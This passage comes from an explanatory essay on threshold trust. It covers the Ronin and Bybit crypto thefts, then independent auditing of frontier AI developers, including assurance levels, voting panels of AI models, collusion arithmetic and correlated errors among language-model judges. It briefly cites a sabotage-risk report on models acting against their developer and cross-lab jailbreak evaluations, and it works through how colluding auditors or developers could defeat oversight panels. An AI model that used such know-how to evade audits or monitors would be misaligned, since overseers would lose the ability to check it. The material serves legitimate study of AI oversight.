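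The old rule also gave every trustee a veto. The IACR called the loss an honest mistake, and nothing suggests otherwise, but a dishonest trustee could have stopped any election by claiming to have lost a key, and nobody could have checked. If that trustee saw the other two decryption shares first, they could work out the result before deciding whether to make the claim, much like Alice hanging up in Blum's coin toss. A single trustee can't do this when any two of the three keys are enough.

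### Ronin: five keys out of nine

The figures in the table assume that the trustees fail independently. The operators of the Ronin bridge made a similar assumption, and it was wrong.

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis runs for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge, which held the money on Ethereum and released it when five of nine validators signed a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022 an attacker who controlled five validators' keys withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a digital currency that tracks the dollar) in two transactions, worth more than $600 million in total.

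Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, says that the attacker tricked one Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message, broke into the company's network and reached the four keys. The attacker still needed one more signature.

The missing signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran its own validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle, so Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, the attacker used a Sky Mavis server to obtain Axie DAO's signature.

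Two organisations nominally held the five keys, but there was effectively only one, because anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could sign for both. Notland, Li and Nowostawski (2024), in *Cross-Chain Bridging Architectural Design Flaws and Mitigations*, classify Ronin as a bridge run by a single entity and report that the attacker took it over through a single Sky Mavis computer.

A system's nominal threshold is the number of keys its rules require. Its effective threshold is the smallest number of separate organisations, people or machines an attacker must take over to get that many signatures. Ronin's nominal threshold was five, but its effective threshold was one.

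Withdrawals require five of the nine keys, so an attacker who wants to block them rather than steal money must keep five validators from signing, which leaves only four. The table shows the numbers for theft and for blocking, assuming that each of the other four validators had its own operator.

| Arrangement | Fewest organisations that can steal | Fewest that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9, each key with a different organisation | 5 | 5 |
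| 5 of 9, Sky Mavis holds four | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 9, Sky Mavis holds four and can sign for Axie DAO | 1 | 2 |
| 8 of 9, Sky Mavis holds four | 5 | 1 |

The forgotten permission let Sky Mavis use Axie DAO's signature but not stop Axie DAO from signing. Someone who controlled Sky Mavis could therefore empty the bridge alone but couldn't block honest withdrawals, because Axie DAO and the other four validators could still sign them.

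The last row shows Ronin's emergency remedy. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis originally required five signatures because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck. After the theft it raised the requirement to eight. Stealing would then require signatures from Sky Mavis and four other organisations, but Sky Mavis alone, or any two of the others, could block every withdrawal. The bridge could also stop if two validators fell behind or got stuck, the same faults that had led Sky Mavis to choose five.

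A better way to raise the threshold is to add validators, and Sky Mavis planned to go from nine to 21 within months and eventually to more than 100. This helps only if different people run them. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), which catalogues 72 attacks on bridges, warns that "distinct addresses do not establish independence". In July 2026 the bridge of AFX Trade lost $24 million in much the same way as Ronin. A single operator held the bridge's signing keys in one place, which no one could have learned from the blockchain beforehand. The attacker obtained enough of the keys to approve withdrawals.

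Ahmadvand and colleagues count 11 attacks in which thieves obtained enough signing keys to meet the threshold, with total losses of $1.095 billion. They suggest limiting withdrawals to reduce the damage when a threshold fails. Suppose a bridge allows withdrawals of at most $1 million at once, and this allowance refills at $1 million a day. If its operators notice a theft and stop the bridge within an hour, the thieves can take at most $1.04 million.

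Sky Mavis noticed the Ronin theft after six days, and only because a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Even with that delay, the limit would have kept the loss to about $7 million. An attacker who can lift the limit can still take everything, so the controls on the limit need to be separate from the signing keys. Sky Mavis promised to require human approval for very large withdrawals. It also raised $150 million to help reimburse users and scheduled the bridge to reopen on 28 June, three months after the theft.

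### Bybit: three honest signatures

At Ronin the attacker used the keys without their owners' knowledge, but at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, the owners were tricked into using the keys themselves. Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and moving any of it required three signatures. On 21 February 2025 three authorised people signed what they believed was a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. The transaction gave thieves control of the cold wallet, and they took more than $1.4 billion.

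The signers prepared and approved their transfers on a website called Safe{Wallet}. Attackers had broken into the computer of one of its developers and planted a script in the site, which Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* dates to 19 February, two days before the theft. Forensic investigators later found the script in the browser files of all three signers. As Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, it left other customers alone and worked on Bybit's signers like this:

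1. When a signer was about to approve a transfer, the script saved a copy of it.
2. It replaced the transfer with an instruction to swap the wallet's program for one that the attackers controlled.
3. It sent this instruction to the signer's hardware wallet, the small device that holds the key, and the signer approved it.
4. It put the original transfer back, attached the new signature and passed both on, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

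After the third signature, the attackers submitted the instruction themselves. The wallet checked the signatures and found them valid, because they were.

The hardware wallets received the real instruction, but Rivas and colleagues show that such devices display instructions as long strings of digits, or sometimes not at all. The most important difference from an ordinary transfer was a code set to 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had knowingly signed an instruction with the same code in January. Ben Zhou, the exchange's chief executive, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said the website had shown everyone the correct address, and that he hadn't checked the data on his device.

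No signer was dishonest, and investigators found no break-in at Bybit itself. In the theory, however, a party is corrupted if the adversary controls what it does, whatever its intentions. A signer who approves whatever appears on a screen is controlled by whoever controls the screen. All three signers were therefore corrupted when they signed, and a three-signature rule protects against at most two corrupted signers. They acted together, as corrupted parties do in the theory, but without communicating, because the same script controlled all three screens.

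The effective threshold was again one, because compromising one developer's computer at another company was enough. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all of Bybit's signers used the same website, so requiring every one of them to sign would have failed too, unless someone had carefully read the signing device's screen. In Bybit's security reviews, auditors had examined the wallet's program, but according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), they had not examined the website where people approved transfers.

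### Colluding and being deceived

Colluding and deceived signers count the same towards a threshold, but they call for different defences. Deposits and penalties can deter people who know they are cheating. The Bybit signers were deceived, so a fine could have helped only by making them more careful. Identifying culprits also does little against deception. The signatures showed which three people had approved the instruction, but expelling them would have removed honest employees and left the script in place.

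Honest signers will refuse to sign once they see what they are approving, so Trail of Bits recommends a second check on a separate machine. If each of the three signers had an even chance of spotting the false instruction on their own device, all three would have missed it only one time in eight. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes automating this check, so that each signing machine independently computes what an instruction would do before signing it. Neither measure stops colluders, who already know what they are signing. Stopping them requires signers with different employers and interests, but such signers wouldn't have helped at Bybit if they had all used the same website.

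Safe{Wallet}'s operators rebuilt their systems and replaced their credentials, DL News reported. They also added a check that a signature matches the transaction it comes with. Rivas and colleagues think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could make transfers but had no general instruction for running outside code. Three deceived signers could then still have sent money to the wrong address, but could not have given away control of the whole wallet. Like a withdrawal limit, such a wallet reduces what an attacker can do with a full set of signatures.

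The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korean hackers in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), as it had the Ronin theft. Bybit remained the largest cryptocurrency theft until October 2026, when Binance lost $6.3 billion. Donnelly (2026) found in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems had signed the attacker's payments automatically, so there was no group of human signers to deceive.

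An attack on the KelpDAO bridge in April 2026 shows that a separate screen isn't always enough. The bridge released funds on the approval of a single verifier, a service that reads one blockchain and reports its events to another. The attacker tampered with the verifier's data feed without touching its key. The verifier then approved a payment that matched the false data, and the bridge lost $292 million.

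Here the signer could have known exactly what it was signing and still have been wrong about whether to sign. A second verifier with its own data feed would have refused, but one using the same feed would have approved. Ahmadvand and colleagues also describe attacks in which the misleading event really appears on the original blockchain, for example when a relayer identifies a token only by its symbol and accepts a worthless one with the same symbol. Every honest verifier that applies the same faulty rule will approve the payment, regardless of how many there are or where they get their data.

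## 2025 and 2026: panels of auditors for AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI systems hold most of the evidence about whether those systems are safe, and they keep much of it confidential. An outside auditor can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion, but the public has to trust the auditor. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would spread that trust across more auditors, groups of AI models that vote, or computers that neither side controls.

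### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditors must take on trust. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment.

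| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months and read some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Spend months on tests, internal records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
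| AAL-3 | Monitor the whole company for several years | Collusion among several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The proposal also has rules to keep auditors independent. Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and developers must wait through a cooling-off period. Audit firms should not depend on one client for much of their revenue, and at AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

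At the lower levels, a lead auditor can hire specialists but takes responsibility for the whole audit. Even if ten organisations contribute, a developer that corrupts the lead auditor can change the conclusion, so the effective threshold is one, as it was at Ronin. AAL-3 involves several auditors and depends on at least one of them being honest and competent. AAL-4 calls for several teams, selected independently and with no shared dependencies.

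Only the lowest level, AAL-1, was in use when the proposal appeared. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work or otherwise act against its wishes. Anthropic released it together with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

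Outside access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. None of these arrangements is a panel whose votes decide whether a developer may release a system.

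### AI models that vote

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a voting scheme for AI models instead of auditors. Several models receive the same input, and the system acts only if enough of them agree on what to do. The scheme uses the thresholds from the Byzantine generals problem. To tolerate f faulty models it needs at least 3f + 1 models, of which at least 2f + 1 must agree.

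If one of four models is faulty, three must therefore agree. Any two groups of three share at least two models, and at least one of those works correctly. That model won't endorse two different actions, so the system can't approve both. With five models, two groups of three may share only the faulty one, so four must agree.

A panel needs fewer auditors if each one publishes a signed verdict, because a corrupted auditor then can't tell different colleagues different things. 2f + 1 auditors are then enough for the honest ones to outvote f corrupted ones.

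The proposal is a design, and its main precedent is the Space Shuttle, which had four computers that could outvote a faulty one among them and a fifth as a backup. deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers, to make shared mistakes less likely. In their example, a self-driving car has five models. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. This is sensible if the four are right, but if the fifth is right, the car hits someone. A panel of auditors also has to decide whether one dissenting member should be enough to stop a system.

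### Testing a model without seeing it

An auditor may want to keep its test questions secret so that the developer can't train a model to pass them, and the developer wants to keep the model secret. Secure computation suits this task because each side has a private input and both want the test score.

One way to do this is to use a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that runs an agreed program and certifies which program it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them, and the enclave ran only code that both had approved. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

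This was a trial run, since it used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and both the model and the questions were already public. Either side could also veto any computation, so in secure computation terms, the arrangement protects secrets but doesn't guarantee an output. Beers and Toner note that model owners could refuse any question in every OpenMined deployment so far, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research.

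The enclave serves as the ideal trusted party, so both sides must trust the company that made the chip. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are usually impractical for the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting the chip, but they take a lot of computation. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. An auditor could use such proofs to check that customers are getting the model it tested. The proofs don't show that the model is safe, or that the developer has no other model running elsewhere.

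FlashProve, an open-source prototype for provable inference, has a reported overhead of 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). If this refers to computation, proving one response in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the total. Even a spot check needs a trustworthy source of randomness, because the developer must not be able to predict or influence which responses the auditor picks.

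### How many colluders can force a wrong verdict

Suppose a panel has n auditors, and a system passes if at least k of them approve. Counting is enough to determine what colluding auditors could do under this rule, though the proposals above don't include this analysis.

If the system is unsafe and every honest auditor rejects it, the colluders have to supply all k approvals themselves. A wrongful pass therefore takes k colluders. If the system is safe and every honest auditor approves it, the colluders can block it by leaving the panel with at most k − 1 approvals. They must therefore withhold

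n − (k − 1) = n − k + 1

approvals. For a panel of five, this gives:

| Approvals needed (k) | Colluders who can force a wrongful pass | Colluders who can force a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one kind of error harder to force makes the other easier. Preventing t colluders from forcing either error requires n ≥ 2t + 1, as with Shamir's secret sharing.

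The theory assumes a single adversary, but an audit panel may face two. The developer wants its system to pass, and a competitor might pay to have it blocked. If the developer could corrupt at most three of the five auditors and a competitor at most one, requiring k = 4 approvals protects against both, even though a majority might be corrupted. The right rule also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since a developer can appeal against a wrongful block, but it may be impossible to undo the release of a dangerous system.

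These figures also assume that honest auditors are always right. With k = 3, if one honest auditor misses a fault, two colluders are enough to pass the system. Auditors who share a cause of error could pass it without any colluders.

The rule must also cover auditors who return no verdict. Suppose a system passes if a majority of the verdicts received are approvals, and the developer has corrupted two of five auditors. The developer can refuse access to two of the honest auditors and win the vote by two to one. If the rule instead requires three approvals out of five, refusing access doesn't help the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

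AAL-3's assumption of one honest auditor offers much less protection under some voting rules than others. If three approvals are enough (k = 3), four colluding auditors can outvote the honest one. Only requiring all five approvals (k = 5) guarantees that one honest auditor can stop an unsafe system, but it also lets any corrupted auditor block a safe system.

A panel can combine its verdicts without relying on a fairness theorem, because if the auditors publish signed verdicts, everyone can count them and nobody can learn the result and withhold it from the others. But an auditor who votes last can see whether a false vote would change the outcome and lie only when it would. The panel can prevent this by having everyone commit to a verdict before anyone opens one, and by counting an unopened verdict as a rejection. Changing the outcome still takes the same number of colluders, but they must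 decide whether to lie before they know whether their votes will matter.

### Did anyone find a violation?

When k equals n, the vote is an OR that shows whether any auditor found a violation. An auditor who reports a violation in a public vote may fear losing access to the developer, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for that access. A private vote would let an auditor report a violation without being named.

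Gordon and Katz's OR protocol would deliver such an alarm fairly even if only one auditor is honest. But if the other four collude and all answer no, they would still know that the alarm came from the fifth.

A colluder can still find a violation and answer no. This matters most when auditors divide the work. Suppose five specialists each examine a different risk, and one checks whether the developer's model could help someone make a biological weapon. Corrupting that specialist is enough to hide a violation in that area. An honest majority or a fair protocol doesn't help, since the other four have nothing to report. If t auditors might collude, at least t + 1 would have to examine each risk.

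One corrupted auditor can also raise a false alarm, and a private vote makes that auditor hard to hold accountable. A yes should therefore start an investigation rather than block the system permanently.

### Drawing the panel by lot

A developer that chooses its own auditors can choose corrupted ones. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. Drawing auditors at random from a pool would do more to prevent this, if enough auditors in the pool are honest.

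Suppose there are 30 qualified auditors, 9 of whom would collude with the developer. There are 142,506 ways to choose a panel of five. The number of panels with a corrupted majority is

- 84 × 210 = 17,640 with three corrupted members,
- 126 × 21 = 2,646 with four, and
- 126 with five.

This makes 20,412 panels in total, or 14.3%. With a panel of 15, the chance of a corrupted majority is only 0.7%, because a larger sample is more likely to resemble the pool, in which 30% are corrupted. The chances for some other rules are as follows:

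| Panel size | Approvals needed | Chance that colluders can force a pass | Chance that they can force a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 85.7% |
| 15 | 8 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 10 | 0% | 21.3% |

Requiring four approvals out of five makes a wrongful pass unlikely, but colluders could then block a safe system almost half the time. The larger panel is much better on both counts, but it is expensive. If every member carried out a full AAL-1 audit at the estimated prices, five audits would cost $1.5 million to $3 million and fifteen $4.5 million to $9 million.

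A larger panel helps only if most of the pool is honest. If 15 of the 30 auditors were corrupted, the chance of a corrupted majority would be 50% for either panel size. The calculation also assumes that the developer can't corrupt anyone after the draw. If it can, it needs to corrupt only three members of a panel of five, or eight of a panel of 15.

If the developer and a regulator draw the panel together over a network, Cleve's theorem implies that they cannot guarantee an unbiased draw when either of them may cheat. (This is an inference from the theorem, which is not about audits.) They could number the 142,506 possible panels and call the first half heads and the second half tails, so an unbiased draw would give them a fair coin toss, which the theorem shows no protocol can guarantee under those conditions. The six companies that signed the White House accord also could not guarantee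 an unbiased draw among themselves if three of them might collude.

A fair draw requires an honest majority among the parties who run it. The 30 auditors could run one themselves, because only 9 of them are corrupted. If the developer and the regulator draw from the same pool instead, the honest majority among the auditors does not guarantee a fair draw.

How much a biased draw matters depends on the protocol and on the size of the panel. Suppose the developer and the regulator use Blum's telephone method and the developer sees the result first. If it doesn't like the panel, it hangs up, and the regulator draws another one alone. The developer now has two chances to get a corrupted majority, which raises the probability from 14.3% to

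1 − 0.857 × 0.857 = 26.6%.

With a panel of 15, the probability rises only from 0.7% to 1.4%. The larger panel therefore protects better with this crude protocol than the smaller one would with a perfect draw.

The problem has simple solutions. If only the developer has a reason to quit, the regulator can refuse to approve the system until the draw is complete, and security with abort is then enough. The regulator and developer could also agree to use a future value from a public randomness beacon such as drand. They would have to fix the list of auditors and the beacon's round number beforehand, because otherwise the developer could wait for the value and then propose a list that gives it the panel it wants.

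### Exchanging findings between two laboratories

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public interface. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

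The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's requests conflicted with them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get round a model's safety training. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that in Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better.

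The companies published their findings simultaneously on 27 August. If they had instead exchanged reports in private before deciding what to publish, one company would have had to hand over its report before seeing the other's. The second company could then have read that report and withheld or toned down its own.

Each company could first publish a commitment to its report. This would stop it from changing the report later, but not from refusing to hand it over. The commitment would also let the other company recognise the real report when it arrived, as in Gordon and Katz's 2010 proof that two people can't swap long secrets fairly. If the reports are long and hard to guess, the proof should apply to the two companies too, although Gordon and Katz don't discuss audits.

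The companies could hand over their findings one test at a time, so that a quitter would be at most one test ahead. But some findings are worth far more than others, and a company could quit just before it was due to hand over its most valuable one. Giving both reports to a third party that releases them together would be safer. The two companies may also want to work together again, which would discourage them from quitting, as the risk of losing a deposit would.

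A similar problem arises between a developer and the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

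METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal which depended on evidence it couldn't show. This resembles identifiable abort in secure computation, because readers don't get the full output but know who withheld it. This is much better than a silent omission, though readers can't check METR's reasoning.

### When the law can compel an answer

A fair objection is that Cleve's theorem is about protocols without penalties, while the law can enforce an audit. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and a regulator can fine it or stop it from selling a product. If the penalty for withdrawing from an audit is worse than the consequences of a bad result, a developer has no reason to withdraw.

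The objection is right where such laws exist and somebody enforces them. But the White House pledges are voluntary, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Some states have begun to change this. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the future role of AI auditors to that of financial accounting firms, which investigate companies and verify that they comply with the law.

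Relying on the law also brings back a trusted party, in the same limited role as the judge in Blum's divorce example. The court must be honest and have power over everyone involved.

A court must also be able to tell who broke off the audit. If an auditor claims that a developer refused access and the developer replies that the auditor never asked, the court may have no way to decide between them. Private lines cause the same problem for identifiable abort. Auditors and developers could avoid it by sending every request and reply through a shared log that neither can alter. Even then, a court can punish a false "no violation found" only if evidence of the violation comes to light, whereas it can punish a refusal immediately.

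Rival states have no common court that can compel them both. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 audits may eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Suppose each country appointed three members of a panel of six and could tell them how to vote. If a pass required four approvals, either country could block any system on its own. If it required three, either could pass its own systems whatever the other side found. No threshold would prevent both, because a panel needs at least seven members to stop three colluders from either forcing a pass or blocking one. The two countries would have to agree on a neutral seventh member, and they couldn't safely choose one by a remote coin toss.

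## Correlated and colluding auditors: counting the independent members of a panel

A corruption threshold of t protects a panel against any t failing auditors, whatever made them fail, but choosing t is hard. Suppose each of five auditors misses 10% of faults. If they miss them independently, a majority of the panel misses only 0.9% of faults. If they all miss the same faults, a majority misses 10%, and the panel is no better than a single auditor.

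Software engineers faced this problem when they tried to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote, assuming the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

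Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so only about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher doesn't explain the result. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

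*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of the 48 programs that passed the first tests failed together, compared with 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

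Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that two shared, because the two outvoted the correct program.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

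Auditors increasingly use language models to read records and grade test results, so their panels can inherit the models' shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

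Shared errors can make a panel's majority vote less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and when several were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

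Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

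### Effective votes

Kohli measured how many independent judges the panel was worth. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. A panel of n judges then has

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

effective votes. The formula comes from survey sampling. The share of judges who are wrong varies from one item to the next, and it varies more if they tend to err together. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose share would vary by the same amount. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

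| Correlation (ρ) | 3 auditors | 5 auditors | 9 auditors | 15 auditors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

By this measure, three auditors with a correlation of 0.1 are worth nearly as much as any number of auditors with a correlation of 0.39.

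*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.36, among 21 AI judges of online product data, which gives them about 2.6 effective votes. That panel outperformed each of its members, so a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Human panels may be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the same sentences would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the people were often divided. But on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes.

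Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce the errors that auditors share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 models by reading their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly.

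The reason is that joint misses also depend on how often each auditor errs. If two auditors each miss a share p of faults, they both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving p to 5% reduces it to 2.0%. A more independent auditor is therefore a poor choice if it is much less competent.

Measuring shared errors normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by asking each model about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method can't detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models may share more errors than it finds.

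### Failures that pairs don't reveal

It is tempting to round a panel's effective votes to a whole number and use that as n in a threshold rule. This doesn't work, because the formula uses only correlations between pairs. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of fault, and two panels of three auditors miss them as follows:

| Kind of fault | Who misses it in panel 1 | Who misses it in panel 2 |
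|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, each auditor misses half of the faults and any two auditors miss a quarter of them together, as independent auditors would. The correlation between any two auditors is zero, so both panels have three effective votes. But all three auditors in panel 1 miss every fault of the first kind, while at least one auditor in panel 2 catches each fault.

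In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved in general that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong, so no vote among the models could have solved them. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

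### A floor that more auditors can't lower

Nuclear and aviation engineers have long separated failures with a common cause from independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same idea to auditors who use AI. Suppose that all the auditors on a panel share a component, such as a model or a data source. With probability γ, a fault exploits a weakness in that component and every auditor misses it. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability q. The probability that k auditors all miss a fault is then

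γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Adding auditors shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the panel's miss rate can't fall below γ. An auditor who doesn't share the component could catch these faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander put γ at about 4.6% for auditors that each miss 10% of faults and use models from different companies. But the same pairwise correlation is consistent with a model that has no floor, in which faults vary in difficulty but none is certain to escape.

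| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a common cause | All miss, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns differ only once there are three or more auditors, so no study of pairs can show which is right. As Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, 4.6% is only the highest floor consistent with the data. Chen's 67 models failed together more often than their pairwise correlations would imply, which is some evidence for a floor, but they were solving maths problems rather than auditing.

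Only the correlation behind these figures comes from a measurement. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived it from Kohli's panel, whose nine judges had about two effective votes. They assumed the 10% miss rate and most of their other inputs. For a company's own audit team that uses a model from the same family as the system it checks, they assume that 90% of misses have a common cause and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Under these assumptions, the second model exposes only 5.9% of the faults that the first one missed. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

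Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare two ways to improve such an audit. An outside firm that uses the same model family reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case. An in-house team with unrelated models, a fixed rule-checking program and tamper-evident records reports 51.6%. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than who employs the auditor, but the comparison depends heavily on the assumed reporting rates.

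### A quorum that limits correlation

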